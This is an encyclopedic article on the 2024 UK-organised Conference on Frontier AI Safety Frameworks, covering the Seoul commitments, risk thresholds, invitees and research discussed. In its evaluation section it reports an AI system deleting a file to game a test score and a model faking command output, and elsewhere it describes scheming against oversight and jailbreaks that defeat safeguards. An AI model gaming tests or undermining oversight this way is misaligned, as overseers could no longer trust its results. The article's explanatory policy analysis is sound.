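# The 2024 Conference on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

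## What AI companies promised at the Seoul summit

The Conference on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks was an invitation-only meeting of AI companies and researchers, held in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024 to support promises that 16 AI companies had made in Seoul six months earlier. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies AI, organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. GovAI calls the event the Conference on Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

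Governments held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the second, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on its opening day. In this voluntary agreement, each company's main promise is to publish a safety framework, which is a policy for finding severe risks from its AI models and keeping those risks below stated limits. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

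### The eight commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) applies only to "frontier AI", which it defines as general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. It lists eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes".

Five of the eight commitments concern the first outcome, managing risk. Under Commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before they release it and, "as appropriate", before and during its training. They look at what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well its safeguards work. They also consider the results of model evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, here mainly dangerous ones. Outside testers and governments may supply some of these results, again "as appropriate".

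Commitment II came up repeatedly in later arguments. Companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "intolerable", and to check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close. They also promised to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", to explain how they arrived at each threshold, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations.

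Under Commitment III, a company explains how it will choose and apply mitigations, the measures that lower a risk. These include changing how the model behaves and securing the weights of unreleased models. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Commitment IV covers what the company does if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It continues to develop or release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" it does not develop or deploy the model at all. Under Commitment V, companies promise to keep getting better at the first four and to contribute to shared best practice and international standards.

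The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, Commitment VI, in which companies promise to follow the first five commitments and to assign people, responsibilities and money to the task.

The third is transparency. Under Commitment VII, companies must report publicly on how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where publication would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". Under Commitment VIII, they should explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company with no outside involvement could comply by saying so.

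The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why.

### How a safety framework works

Commitments I to IV describe a procedure, which is easiest to follow using the example of an imaginary model that a signatory has just trained. The example comes from a primer by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The primer is partly advocacy, because its author helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but it describes their weak points frankly.

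The company starts by identifying a threat, for example that the model could take the place of an expert adviser and guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make one, and fewer still also want to. A model that gave the knowledge to anyone who asked would greatly increase the number of people with both the knowledge and the desire to make one.

Next the company needs a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, where "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company adds protections or stops. A risk threshold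 would limit the harm itself, for example by setting a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. The Seoul text permits either kind, or a mixture.

The next step, testing the model, is difficult because nobody can give it to a group of novices and see how many of them build the weapon. Testers can approximate that experiment by setting novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless microbe, but such trials are slow and expensive. In 2024, testers usually asked the model questions about biology and chemistry instead. These cheaper tests are mostly informative when a model does badly, because a model that does worse than a person without AI help is unlikely to replace an expert. If a model does well, the company knows only that it needs to investigate further.

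A high score can mislead because the model may have memorised the answers, and a low one because the testers may not have tried hard enough. A model can reveal new abilities when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it extra tools. A careful company therefore leaves a buffer and acts when the tests suggest that a threshold is near. If the imaginary model answers the questions well, and a laboratory trial then finds that it gives novices real help, though somewhat short of the 10 percent mark, a framework with a buffer triggers the protections.

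The company now adds mitigations. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second AI system to watch for misuse, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. It hires a red team to attack these defences. It also has to secure the model's weights, because anyone who holds them can undo the refusal training with modest effort, and the other defences then hardly matter. A company that publishes its weights gives up this protection, so the procedure is poorly suited to developers of open models.

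If the red team gets past the defences, the company cannot release the model until it has better ones. Red teams normally did get through in 2024, when certain patterns of dialogue could "jailbreak" almost any model into ignoring its rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, the company also may not store a model above the threshold on servers it cannot secure, which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear. If the defences hold, the company may go ahead. Some researchers want it to explain why it believes they hold in a safety case, which the Seoul text does not require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

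### Who signed, and who already had a framework

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere was Canadian, Mistral AI French and Zhipu.ai Chinese.

The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, limits the promise to publish safety frameworks to companies that "have not done so already". The Carnegie Endowment counted three companies that had already published frameworks in any detail, and these differed more than their shared label suggests.

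Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter rules at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in its announcement that the scheme implied a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety measures. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which staff score each model, with and without mitigations, from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI may release a model only if its score with mitigations is "medium" or lower, and may develop it further only if that score is "high" or lower.

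Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one of these levels. They called the framework exploratory and hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025. It did not yet specify mitigations for each level, and the company was to choose them case by case.

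All three documents have since changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions of Anthropic's document. One of them, version 2.0, appeared in October 2024, the month before the conference.

The other 13 signatories had about nine months to produce something comparable. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the agreement, records one change since publication, the addition of more organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Because they joined after the November conference, three days before the Paris summit opened, the conference was about the promises of the original 16.

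### What the text left open

The agreement did not settle who decides how much risk is too much. The companies write the thresholds. They are to take input from trusted actors, but they need to consult governments only "as appropriate", which lets them choose when to ask, and no clause obliges them to follow the advice. In a second press release, the UK government put this more strongly than the agreement does, writing that developers "will take input from governments and AI Safety Institutes". The agreement defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which was the United States for nine of the 16. Britain had helped to broker the deal but was home government to none of them, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from its parent.

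According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Governments had not yet set these thresholds, so companies were due to publish their own limits by February 2025 without a common government threshold to compare them with.

The companies' existing frameworks already set different limits, so the same accident could fall under one policy but not another. Anthropic's policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and counted only harm that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's gave a similar dollar figure but no number of deaths, referring instead to "the severe harm or death of many individuals", and it had no such test of causation.

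The Seoul text also leaves measurement unresolved. It requires that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but it offers no method. Nobody had a good one at the time. OpenAI called its own risk levels speculative, and the Carnegie Endowment's open questions included how to tell whether a model has a given dangerous ability and whether a mitigation is sufficient. The definition of frontier AI has a similar problem. Read literally, it exempts any company whose models trail the leaders, but the text does not specify who judges whether a model trails.

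The agreement provides for no inspector, and no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Commitment VI leaves each company to supervise itself. There was some reason to worry about this in May 2024, when Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the agreement, noted that four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to let AISI test their models before release, and that, according to Politico, three had not given that access by late April. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

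Several supporters of the deal expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. In the meantime, outsiders could at least hold a company to its published framework, but only if the framework was specific. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks that companies published after Seoul, found many of the commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

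In mid-2024, thirteen of the companies still had to write a safety framework, and the three that already had one regarded it as a draft. Commitment V bound all of them to contribute to best practice that barely existed. The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the public notice of the meeting, called the Seoul promises "a laudable step" but only the first, because the science was young. It invited signatories to bring drafts for criticism, and one of its questions for participants was who should set thresholds and why. The meeting in late November left the companies about eleven weeks to revise their drafts before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

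## How the conference was organised and who was invited

The British government announced the conference two months ahead in a press release of 19 September 2024, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*. According to the release, the conference would last a day and a half and consist of workshops, discussions and "a targeted day of talks between signatory companies and researchers". AISI was to lead it and GovAI was to co-host.

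GovAI, a non-profit with about 30 full-time staff, then based in Oxford, already worked with both the government and the companies. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that during the year it lent staff to AISI and AISI's parent ministry, published papers on safety cases with AISI, and gave some signatories feedback on their frameworks.

GovAI called the event the Conference on Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it shortened to FAISC. Some writers use the same abbreviation for the commitments themselves, which can mislead anyone searching for records of the meeting. For example, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) uses "FAISC signatories" to mean the companies that signed in Seoul.

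One day before the British announcement, the US government had announced a much more public event, the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to be held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The conference overlapped with that meeting on 21 November, although it is often described as coming straight afterwards. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the Network brought together bodies from nine countries and the European Union. AI developers, academics and civil society leaders also attended, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a talk. Many of the people AISI wanted were therefore likely to be in the city already.

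### How the organisers chose the invitees

Most of what is public about the selection comes from a UK Freedom of Information request. On 20 September, the day after the announcement, a member of the public asked who had been invited, by what criteria and at whose expense. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI is part of, replied on 27 September. Its *Response* (2024) describes two audiences. The primary one was staff of the signatory companies who were working on the commitments, including technical staff. The secondary one was researchers in related areas, such as experts in risk modelling.

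Attendees were to pay their own costs. The department would consider covering travel, and possibly accommodation, for individual researchers who could not otherwise come, but it expected few such cases. It ruled out help for anyone working for a private company. It had not fixed a budget for AISI's own attendance and intended to send few people. It refused to name individual invitees because their names were personal data.

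On 28 September, the requester replied that "numerous researchers" fitted the department's description, so it could not be the criterion that had separated the invited from the rest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024), dated 7 October, added that researchers qualified through "high quality work" on the topics listed in the call for submissions. It also said that the organisers had looked for hands-on experience across both audiences, either of the technical research or of writing a safety framework inside a company.

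This still left the judgement of quality to the organisers. A researcher without an invitation could write to an email address at GovAI, and the organisers would apply the same criteria if there was room. The department confirmed that it had no other arrangements for people who wanted to take part. AISI's public notice did not mention this route, and its call for submissions was addressed to people who already had invitations.

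### The organisations on the October list

The second reply also listed 44 organisations. The sentence introducing them, "The signatories to the commitments are researchers from", is garbled. Read literally, it makes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the University of York signatories of the Seoul agreement. None of the 16 companies that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in May appears on the list, so it almost certainly covers only the secondary audience. It shows whom the organisers had invited by early October, about six weeks before the event, but not who attended.

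The department gave the names in no clear order. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type | Organisations invited |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | UK AI Safety Institute, US AI Safety Institute, EU AI Office, US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| Evaluators and technical safety groups | Apollo Research, METR, Haize Labs, Gray Swan AI, Pattern Labs, Redwood Research, Scale AI, Centre for AI Safety, Epoch AI |
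| Universities and research institutes | MIT, Stanford, UC Berkeley, Northeastern, York, City University of London, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Centre for Human-compatible AI, Centre for Information Technology Policy, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Krueger AI Safety Lab, Alan Turing Institute, Vector Institute |
| Policy institutes | Carnegie Endowment, RAND, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, Federation of American Scientists, Tony Blair Institute, GovAI |
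| Critics of industry and rights groups | AI Now Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute, Centre for Democracy and Technology |
| Supporters of open models | Mozilla, Hugging Face, Allen Institute for AI |
| Others | Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Open Philanthropy (a funder) |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a surprising inclusion, and the department did not explain individual choices. However, the call for submissions covered what AI companies could learn from other industries, and nuclear regulators have spent decades deciding how small the chance of a severe accident must be. York and City University of London also have long-established groups working on the safety of engineered systems.

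The EU AI Office oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, so its staff would have met companies they were about to supervise. The list also included AI Now, a New York research institute known for criticising the power of large technology companies, so the organisers appear to have invited critics of the industry as well as its supporters.

A milder version of that complaint is harder to dismiss, because GovAI helped choose the guests and had ties to several of them. GovAI lists Open Philanthropy among its large donors for 2024. Its board included people who worked at RAND and at the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, as well as the founding director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Allan Dafoe, who helped write Google DeepMind's announcement of its safety framework, left GovAI's board during the year. The field was small in 2024, and any competent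 organiser would probably have drawn up a similar list. But the requester had asked how the organisers chose among many qualified people, and outsiders can't tell from a criterion of "high quality work" whether guests were invited on merit or because the organisers knew them.

Nearly every organisation on the list is British or American, apart from the EU AI Office, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Mohamed bin Zayed University in Abu Dhabi. None is Chinese or South Korean, though both countries had signatories. Of the ten members of the International Network, which was meeting in the same city that week, only the British, American and EU bodies appear. France's is absent, although AISI billed the conference as a "Road to France" event. The organisers may have added some of the missing organisations later, since they were still considering requests in October.

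### What happened on the day, as far as anyone has reported

The published figures for the size of the event differ slightly. The AI Security Institute announced a plan for "approximately 100 attendees". In October the department put the capacity limit at 90. After the event, GovAI reported that 100 representatives of signatory companies, academia and civil society had taken part. The organisers may have found more room, the limit may have excluded their own staff, or GovAI may have rounded up. One person from each of the 44 organisations on the October list would have filled almost half of the 90 places, leaving just under three for each signatory.

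Nobody has published a count of the signatories that attended. GovAI's phrase "signatory companies" could mean all 16 or only a handful. The number matters because the companies that still had to write a framework stood to gain most from the meeting.

GovAI describes the conference as "academic-style", with presentations on 51 accepted papers, about one for every two participants. "Accepted" implies that someone reviewed the submissions, though GovAI does not say how many were rejected. Fifty-one consecutive 15-minute talks would take nearly 13 hours, leaving little of the day and a half for the promised workshops, so the organisers must have run sessions in parallel, kept the talks very short or used posters.

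GovAI adds that the discussions produced "several areas of consensus" and directions for future work, but does not name any of them in that passage. The consensus could have been on something contentious, such as who should set the thresholds for intolerable risk, or on something hardly anyone disputed, such as the need for more research on model evaluations. The phrase is therefore very weak evidence that the conference settled anything.

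AISI had said that it would publish "a lightly edited set of conference proceedings, including most submissions" close to the date of the event. The proceedings, the programme and a list of the 51 papers do not appear to be public. AISI's page about the conference still describes it in the future tense.

The nearest thing to an official synthesis is *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which AISI published on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit. It summarised current thinking among companies, governments and researchers on how to write a framework. Its abstract does not mention the conference.

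Firmer evidence comes from the acknowledgements of a short January 2025 paper, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025). Haydn Belfield, who worked at the University of Cambridge, thanks "participants and organisers" of the conference for feedback on earlier versions. People connected with the conference therefore gave feedback on at least one draft, as the organisers had intended, but the acknowledgement does not show whether they also did so for a company's draft framework.

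### Whether the meeting should have been closed

The department called the event "a closed one, primarily held for signatories". The best reason for closing it was that companies might bring drafts. If a company publicly proposes a strict threshold and later loosens it, journalists can report a retreat. At an open event, a cautious company would therefore present only text that its lawyers had already approved, and by then criticism comes too late to change much. Companies also could not usefully discuss weaknesses in the protection of their model weights in front of people who might try to steal them.

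Belfield observes that companies may raise competition law concerns if they share sensitive commercial information privately with rivals, but that the law need not stop them from giving it to the public or to governments. He suggests that companies share only what is necessary, or share it through a third party or a government process. He was writing about information on planned training runs, not this meeting, but the same reasoning offers some support for having a government body and a research institute as hosts.

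The objection to the closed format is that outsiders cannot check what came of it. Suppose several researchers told a company in November that its threshold for biological weapons was too vague, and the company published the same wording in February. The public would not know that the company had ignored a warning. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the critics on the October list attended or shared in the "consensus". In its September press release, the UK government promised "a transparent and collaborative approach for developers". AISI published the questions in advance, which was a real step towards openness, but the organisers published almost nothing about the answers.

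Other private discussions held around the same time left fuller records. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024, nine days before the conference, and on an online workshop in December. It names more than 30 participants and states that they do not necessarily endorse its recommendations, which protects them from being held to every line. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, lists participants with their employers, including Meta, Cohere and the Technology Innovation Institute, all signatories of the Seoul commitments.

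Those meetings are an imperfect comparison because they did not centre on companies' unpublished policies. A company might send someone to discuss openness under their own name but refuse to show a draft framework on the same terms. That is a reason to keep the drafts and any frank remarks about them private, but not to withhold the list of organisations that attended, the points of consensus or the research papers, most of which the organisers had planned to publish.

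## The questions put to participants and the answers researchers offered

The questions are the best-documented part of the conference, because AISI published its call for submissions in full. The call listed 12 topics: four on improving safety frameworks, five on managing risk, one on companies' internal governance and two on outside scrutiny.

The answers are harder to trace. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, announced in *FAISC submission accepted* (2024) that the organisers had accepted a paper by its researchers, who also took part in a workshop at the event. Other work from those months addresses the same questions but includes no such confirmation. Belfield's paper, which participants commented on, may well have been one of the 51.

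### Improving frameworks that nobody had tested

AISI asked how companies could strengthen their existing frameworks, what they could borrow from other industries, and how frameworks would have to change as AI became more capable. It also asked what help companies needed if they had not yet written a framework.

These questions were difficult because no framework had a track record. Frameworks exist to prevent rare catastrophes, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether they work. Companies also have to write the rules for a model nobody has seen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* presents writing the rules in advance as the main advantage, since a company that has already settled its thresholds, tests and mitigations can deal with problems in a principled way.

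Critics therefore have to judge the document itself. GovAI had proposed a way to do this in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which has seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), and 21 more specific indicators of what to look for.

| Category | Criterion | What a grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether evidence and expert opinion support the claim that the framework would keep risk acceptable |
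| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it has safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Whether the company has the technology, skills and resources to keep its promises |
| Adherence | Compliance | Whether staff have clear responsibilities and incentives, and whether anyone monitors them |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether those staff have enough resources and independence |
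| Assurance | Transparency | Whether the commitments are clear, complete and explained |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether independent experts review the framework and auditors check its use |

The simplest way to apply the rubric is to survey outside experts, preferably more than 20. In a Delphi study, the experts also see each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. GovAI's researchers left the grading to governments, academics and civil society, which was sensible because GovAI had advised some of the signatories.

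The rubric acknowledges that many of its criteria depend on subjective judgement, and it gives them no weights, although they matter unequally. A framework could earn an A on five criteria and an F on credibility and robustness, and a casual reader would think it was good even though it would probably not keep anyone safe. The rubric also contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade learns which part of its framework is weak but not what to write instead.

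AISI's *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Buhl and colleagues, offered more practical help. It divided a framework into three areas (identifying and assessing risk, mitigating it, and governance) and described the practices emerging in each. A company starting from nothing could use this as an outline, but doing so risks treating common practices as adequate. GovAI's rubric deliberately separates the two, and raises the possibility that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone could formally verify their safety. A summary of current thinking is unlikely to lead a company to that position. Buhl and colleagues fairly described their paper as a starting point for discussion.

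### Testing what a model can do

The second group of topics covers the steps in managing risk, from evaluating a model to protecting its weights. AISI asked how evaluations might fail to identify risks. It also asked, "How large are the different risks currently?" Six months earlier, in May, companies had promised to keep those risks below set limits.

The Pattern Labs paper, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), is about the first of these problems. The version released in March 2025 describes how hard it is to test whether a model can find new security flaws in software. A tester gives the model flawed code, and the model passes if it exploits the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model may remember the solution if the flaw appeared in its training data, and if not, it can still look the flaw up online. The tester can cut off internet access,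 but real attackers have it, so the test no longer resembles a real attack.

Gekker and colleagues collected other examples of misleading scores. One model wrote a command and its correct output without running the command, evidently because it had seen the puzzle in training. Another AI system had to produce text identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Pass-or-fail marking can also understate a model's abilities, because a model that completes 90 percent of a procedure scores zero, even if a human attacker could easily finish the rest.

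The researchers advise starting from the decision that the test will inform, then working out the threat, the ability that would make the threat serious, and the level at which that ability becomes dangerous, all before writing any test questions. This is sensible, but they did not test whether evaluations designed this way predict danger any better, and they acknowledge that experiments are still needed to validate the approach. Their examples also come mostly from cybersecurity, where, unlike in biology, a computer can check whether an attack worked.

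### Thresholds for intolerable risk

AISI asked how companies defined thresholds, how anyone could check that they were adequate, whether they should depend only on a model's abilities, and who should set them and why.

An invented example shows why companies mostly avoid thresholds that limit the risk itself, even though these seem the obvious choice. Suppose that criminals attempt 20 attacks a year on power grids, and that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.0002 a year, or one every 5,000 years. A company trains a model that would double each attacker's chance of success, which adds another 0.0002 a year. The company's limit on added risk is 0.0001 a year, so it cannot release the model as it stands.

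The company adds mitigations and estimates that they remove 60 percent of the added risk. That leaves 0.00008, which is under the limit, so the company may release the model. But if it underestimated the added risk by a factor of two, the true figure before mitigation was 0.0004. The same mitigations then leave 0.00016, which is over the limit, so the company should not have released the model.

A factor of two is a small error for this kind of number. Nobody can check the estimate against experience when the event is expected once in 5,000 years, so it has to come from expert judgement, and experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. The figure for mitigations is just as uncertain. If they remove only 40 percent of the original estimate, 0.00012 remains and the answer changes again. More people might also make an attempt because the model is available. With 40 attempts a year at the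 doubled chance, the added risk is 0.0006 before mitigations and 0.00024 after them. A company eager to release its model could get the answer it wanted by slightly changing any one of these numbers, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

Companies therefore use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk. Gekker and colleagues describe a decision-maker who fears that software developers at a power station or similar site could use AI to attack it from inside. A model crosses their threshold if it can write code that moves through the site's network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10 percent of attempts. Testers can build a copy of such a network and count the successes. Gekker and colleagues want the experts to agree on what counts as crossing the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute is much more harmful once the results are in and a release depends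 on them.

A capability threshold is a stand-in for risk that leaves out everything outside the model. A model gets the same test score whether 20 people or 2,000 want to attack a power grid, and whether the grid is well or poorly defended. The score also can't show where the pass mark should be. Setting it at 10 percent rather than 1 percent involves a guess about risk, which a company using a capability threshold can keep to itself.

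GovAI's main answer to this problem was *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a June 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. They recommended that companies first state how much risk is too much, use that limit to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. A company that does this has to make its guess about risk openly, when no finished model is waiting for release. They considered regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

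This is probably the best arrangement available, but it does not remove the uncertainty in the example. If the company's risk estimate is wrong by a factor of two, it will put the capability threshold in the wrong place, and the error will carry into every later decision. The approach also doesn't control the total risk across companies unless someone sets a shared limit. If all 16 original signatories each released a model with 0.00008 of added risk, the total could reach almost 0.0013 a year, about 13 times the limit each company had respected. The true total would be lower if the same attackers chose between the models.

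Capability thresholds also lose their main advantage if their wording is vague. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected complaints of this kind about the three earliest frameworks. OpenAI's, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, which reasonable people could interpret differently. Anthropic had not yet finished defining the capabilities that would trigger its higher levels of protection.

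Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted standards bodies to replace these thresholds with a common list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires. Pistillo and Stix explained the idea using a burglar, who cannot open a vault without knowing about locks and cannot work on a lock without steady hands. A company that watched for the simpler skills would have more warning. They sketched such a sequence for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The system must be able to reason that other people can affect it before it can reason about undermining their oversight. Such a list would give no warning of routes that nobody had thought to include, such as a burglar bribing a guard.

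### Showing that a model is safe enough

AISI also asked how anyone could assess whether safeguards were adequate, and which models needed what level of security. Both questions are difficult because attackers adapt. A safeguard that stops every known attack may fail a month later, after someone posts a new one online. Strong security for model weights costs money and also constrains how a company works. Belfield notes that the highest of the five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, defined for AI companies would mean more vetting of staff and tighter restrictions on the hardware and software they use. A company that accepts those restrictions when its rivals do not may fall behind them.

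The simplest safety argument is that a model is too weak to be dangerous, even without safeguards. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI: A Cyber Inability Argument*, by Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues, shows how a company could make that argument about cyberattacks. The company first claims that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable cyber risk. It breaks this claim down by the ways an attacker might use the model and chooses test tasks to represent each one. It then describes the test conditions and reports the results. A critic can point to the exact step that fails, which is hard when a company publishes only scores and a conclusion.

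The weakest step is inferring a general inability from failed tasks. Software has too many kinds of flaw for anyone to test them all, and small changes, such as a different coding style, can change a model's success rate. Gekker and colleagues ask how many similar tasks a model must fail before testers can conclude, with high probability, that it cannot find other flaws of the same type. They recommend some overlap between tests but give no number. The argument also no longer applies once a model is good enough to pass. The company then has to argue that its safeguards work, which is much harder.

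Supporters of safety cases recognised this limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), another GovAI paper, argues that companies could already write rudimentary safety cases, but that those for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. It also warns that it is hard to predict how a frontier AI system might cause harm, because its workings are opaque and its uses open-ended. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the method, lists the cyber template among other safety case research and notes that none of the work it cites on alignment safety cases has been formally peer reviewed.

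### Making a company follow its own rules

AISI devoted a single topic to internal governance. It asked what processes companies had for carrying out their frameworks, where these could improve and what companies could learn from other industries. Internal governance is difficult because the people who test a model work for the company that wants to sell it. A tester who reports a dangerous result may delay a product that hundreds of colleagues have spent months building.

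GovAI's rubric has the most detailed answer among these works. It calls for companies to separate the people who oversee a framework from those who implement it, and to protect the implementers from interference by, for example, the product team. It also suggests rewards for staff who comply, penalties for those who do not, regular drills, and protection for employees who report violations.

A company can promise all of this in a published framework, but readers cannot tell whether the drills take place. The rubric therefore favors auditors over survey respondents to judge such matters, because auditors can interview staff, read financial documents and watch safety tests. But an audit depends on the company's full cooperation, and the Seoul commitments do not require audits.

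### What outsiders should know, and when

The last two topics were transparency and third-party scrutiny. AISI asked what companies should tell the public, what they should tell only selected groups or governments, and how to build an industry of independent evaluators and auditors. The information that outsiders need to check a company can also help its competitors or someone planning an attack.

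Belfield proposes that companies disclose eight things before they start training a frontier model:

- when training should begin and end;
- how much computation it will use;
- what the training data contain, such as biological sequences;
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it may approach a threshold;
- how they will watch for surprises during training;
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how it gets its energy;
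- what security they have in place;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

The items are useful partly because outsiders can check them against each other. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. If a company announces an enormous training run but predicts modest performance, a government has reason to ask questions. Belfield concedes that these relationships are inexact and that abilities can appear unexpectedly, so consistent figures would not prove the company's forecast right.

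Belfield also responds to objections, arguing that disclosure would take little effort because companies already hold the information, and that a very large computing cluster is hard to hide anyway because satellites can photograph its power supply. He would give full security details only to trusted actors such as home governments. The commercial objection is harder to answer, because training dates suggest release dates, the amount of computation reveals costs, and a description of the training data might expose a company to copyright lawsuits. For five of his eight items, he concludes that somebody must weigh these commercial risks against the public benefit, but he does not make that judgement, which the Seoul text already left to the companies.

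Pistillo and Stix concentrated on what companies should tell governments between discovering a capability and releasing the model. They found that companies usually disclosed test results on release or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its safety report until August, so people used the model for almost three months before they could read its risk scores. Pistillo and Stix wanted companies to report precursory capabilities to an AI safety institute as soon as they found them in their own tests. The institutes would warn their counterparts abroad and would protect information about more dangerous capabilities more strictly, classifying it if necessary.

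Pistillo and Stix argue for the institutes on the grounds that most of them are not regulators, so a company can report bad news without handing evidence to a body that might punish it. The EU AI Office is an exception, so they suggest an internal barrier between its safety research and its enforcement work, or some protection from liability for companies that come forward. They point to EU cartel law, under which the first company to supply enough evidence for an investigation escapes the fine.

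## What companies published afterwards and how far the conference shaped it

Around the time of the Paris summit, six signatories published new safety frameworks, and a seventh, Google DeepMind, revised its May 2024 framework.

| Company | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | 3 February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
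| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 or 10 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, version 1 | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
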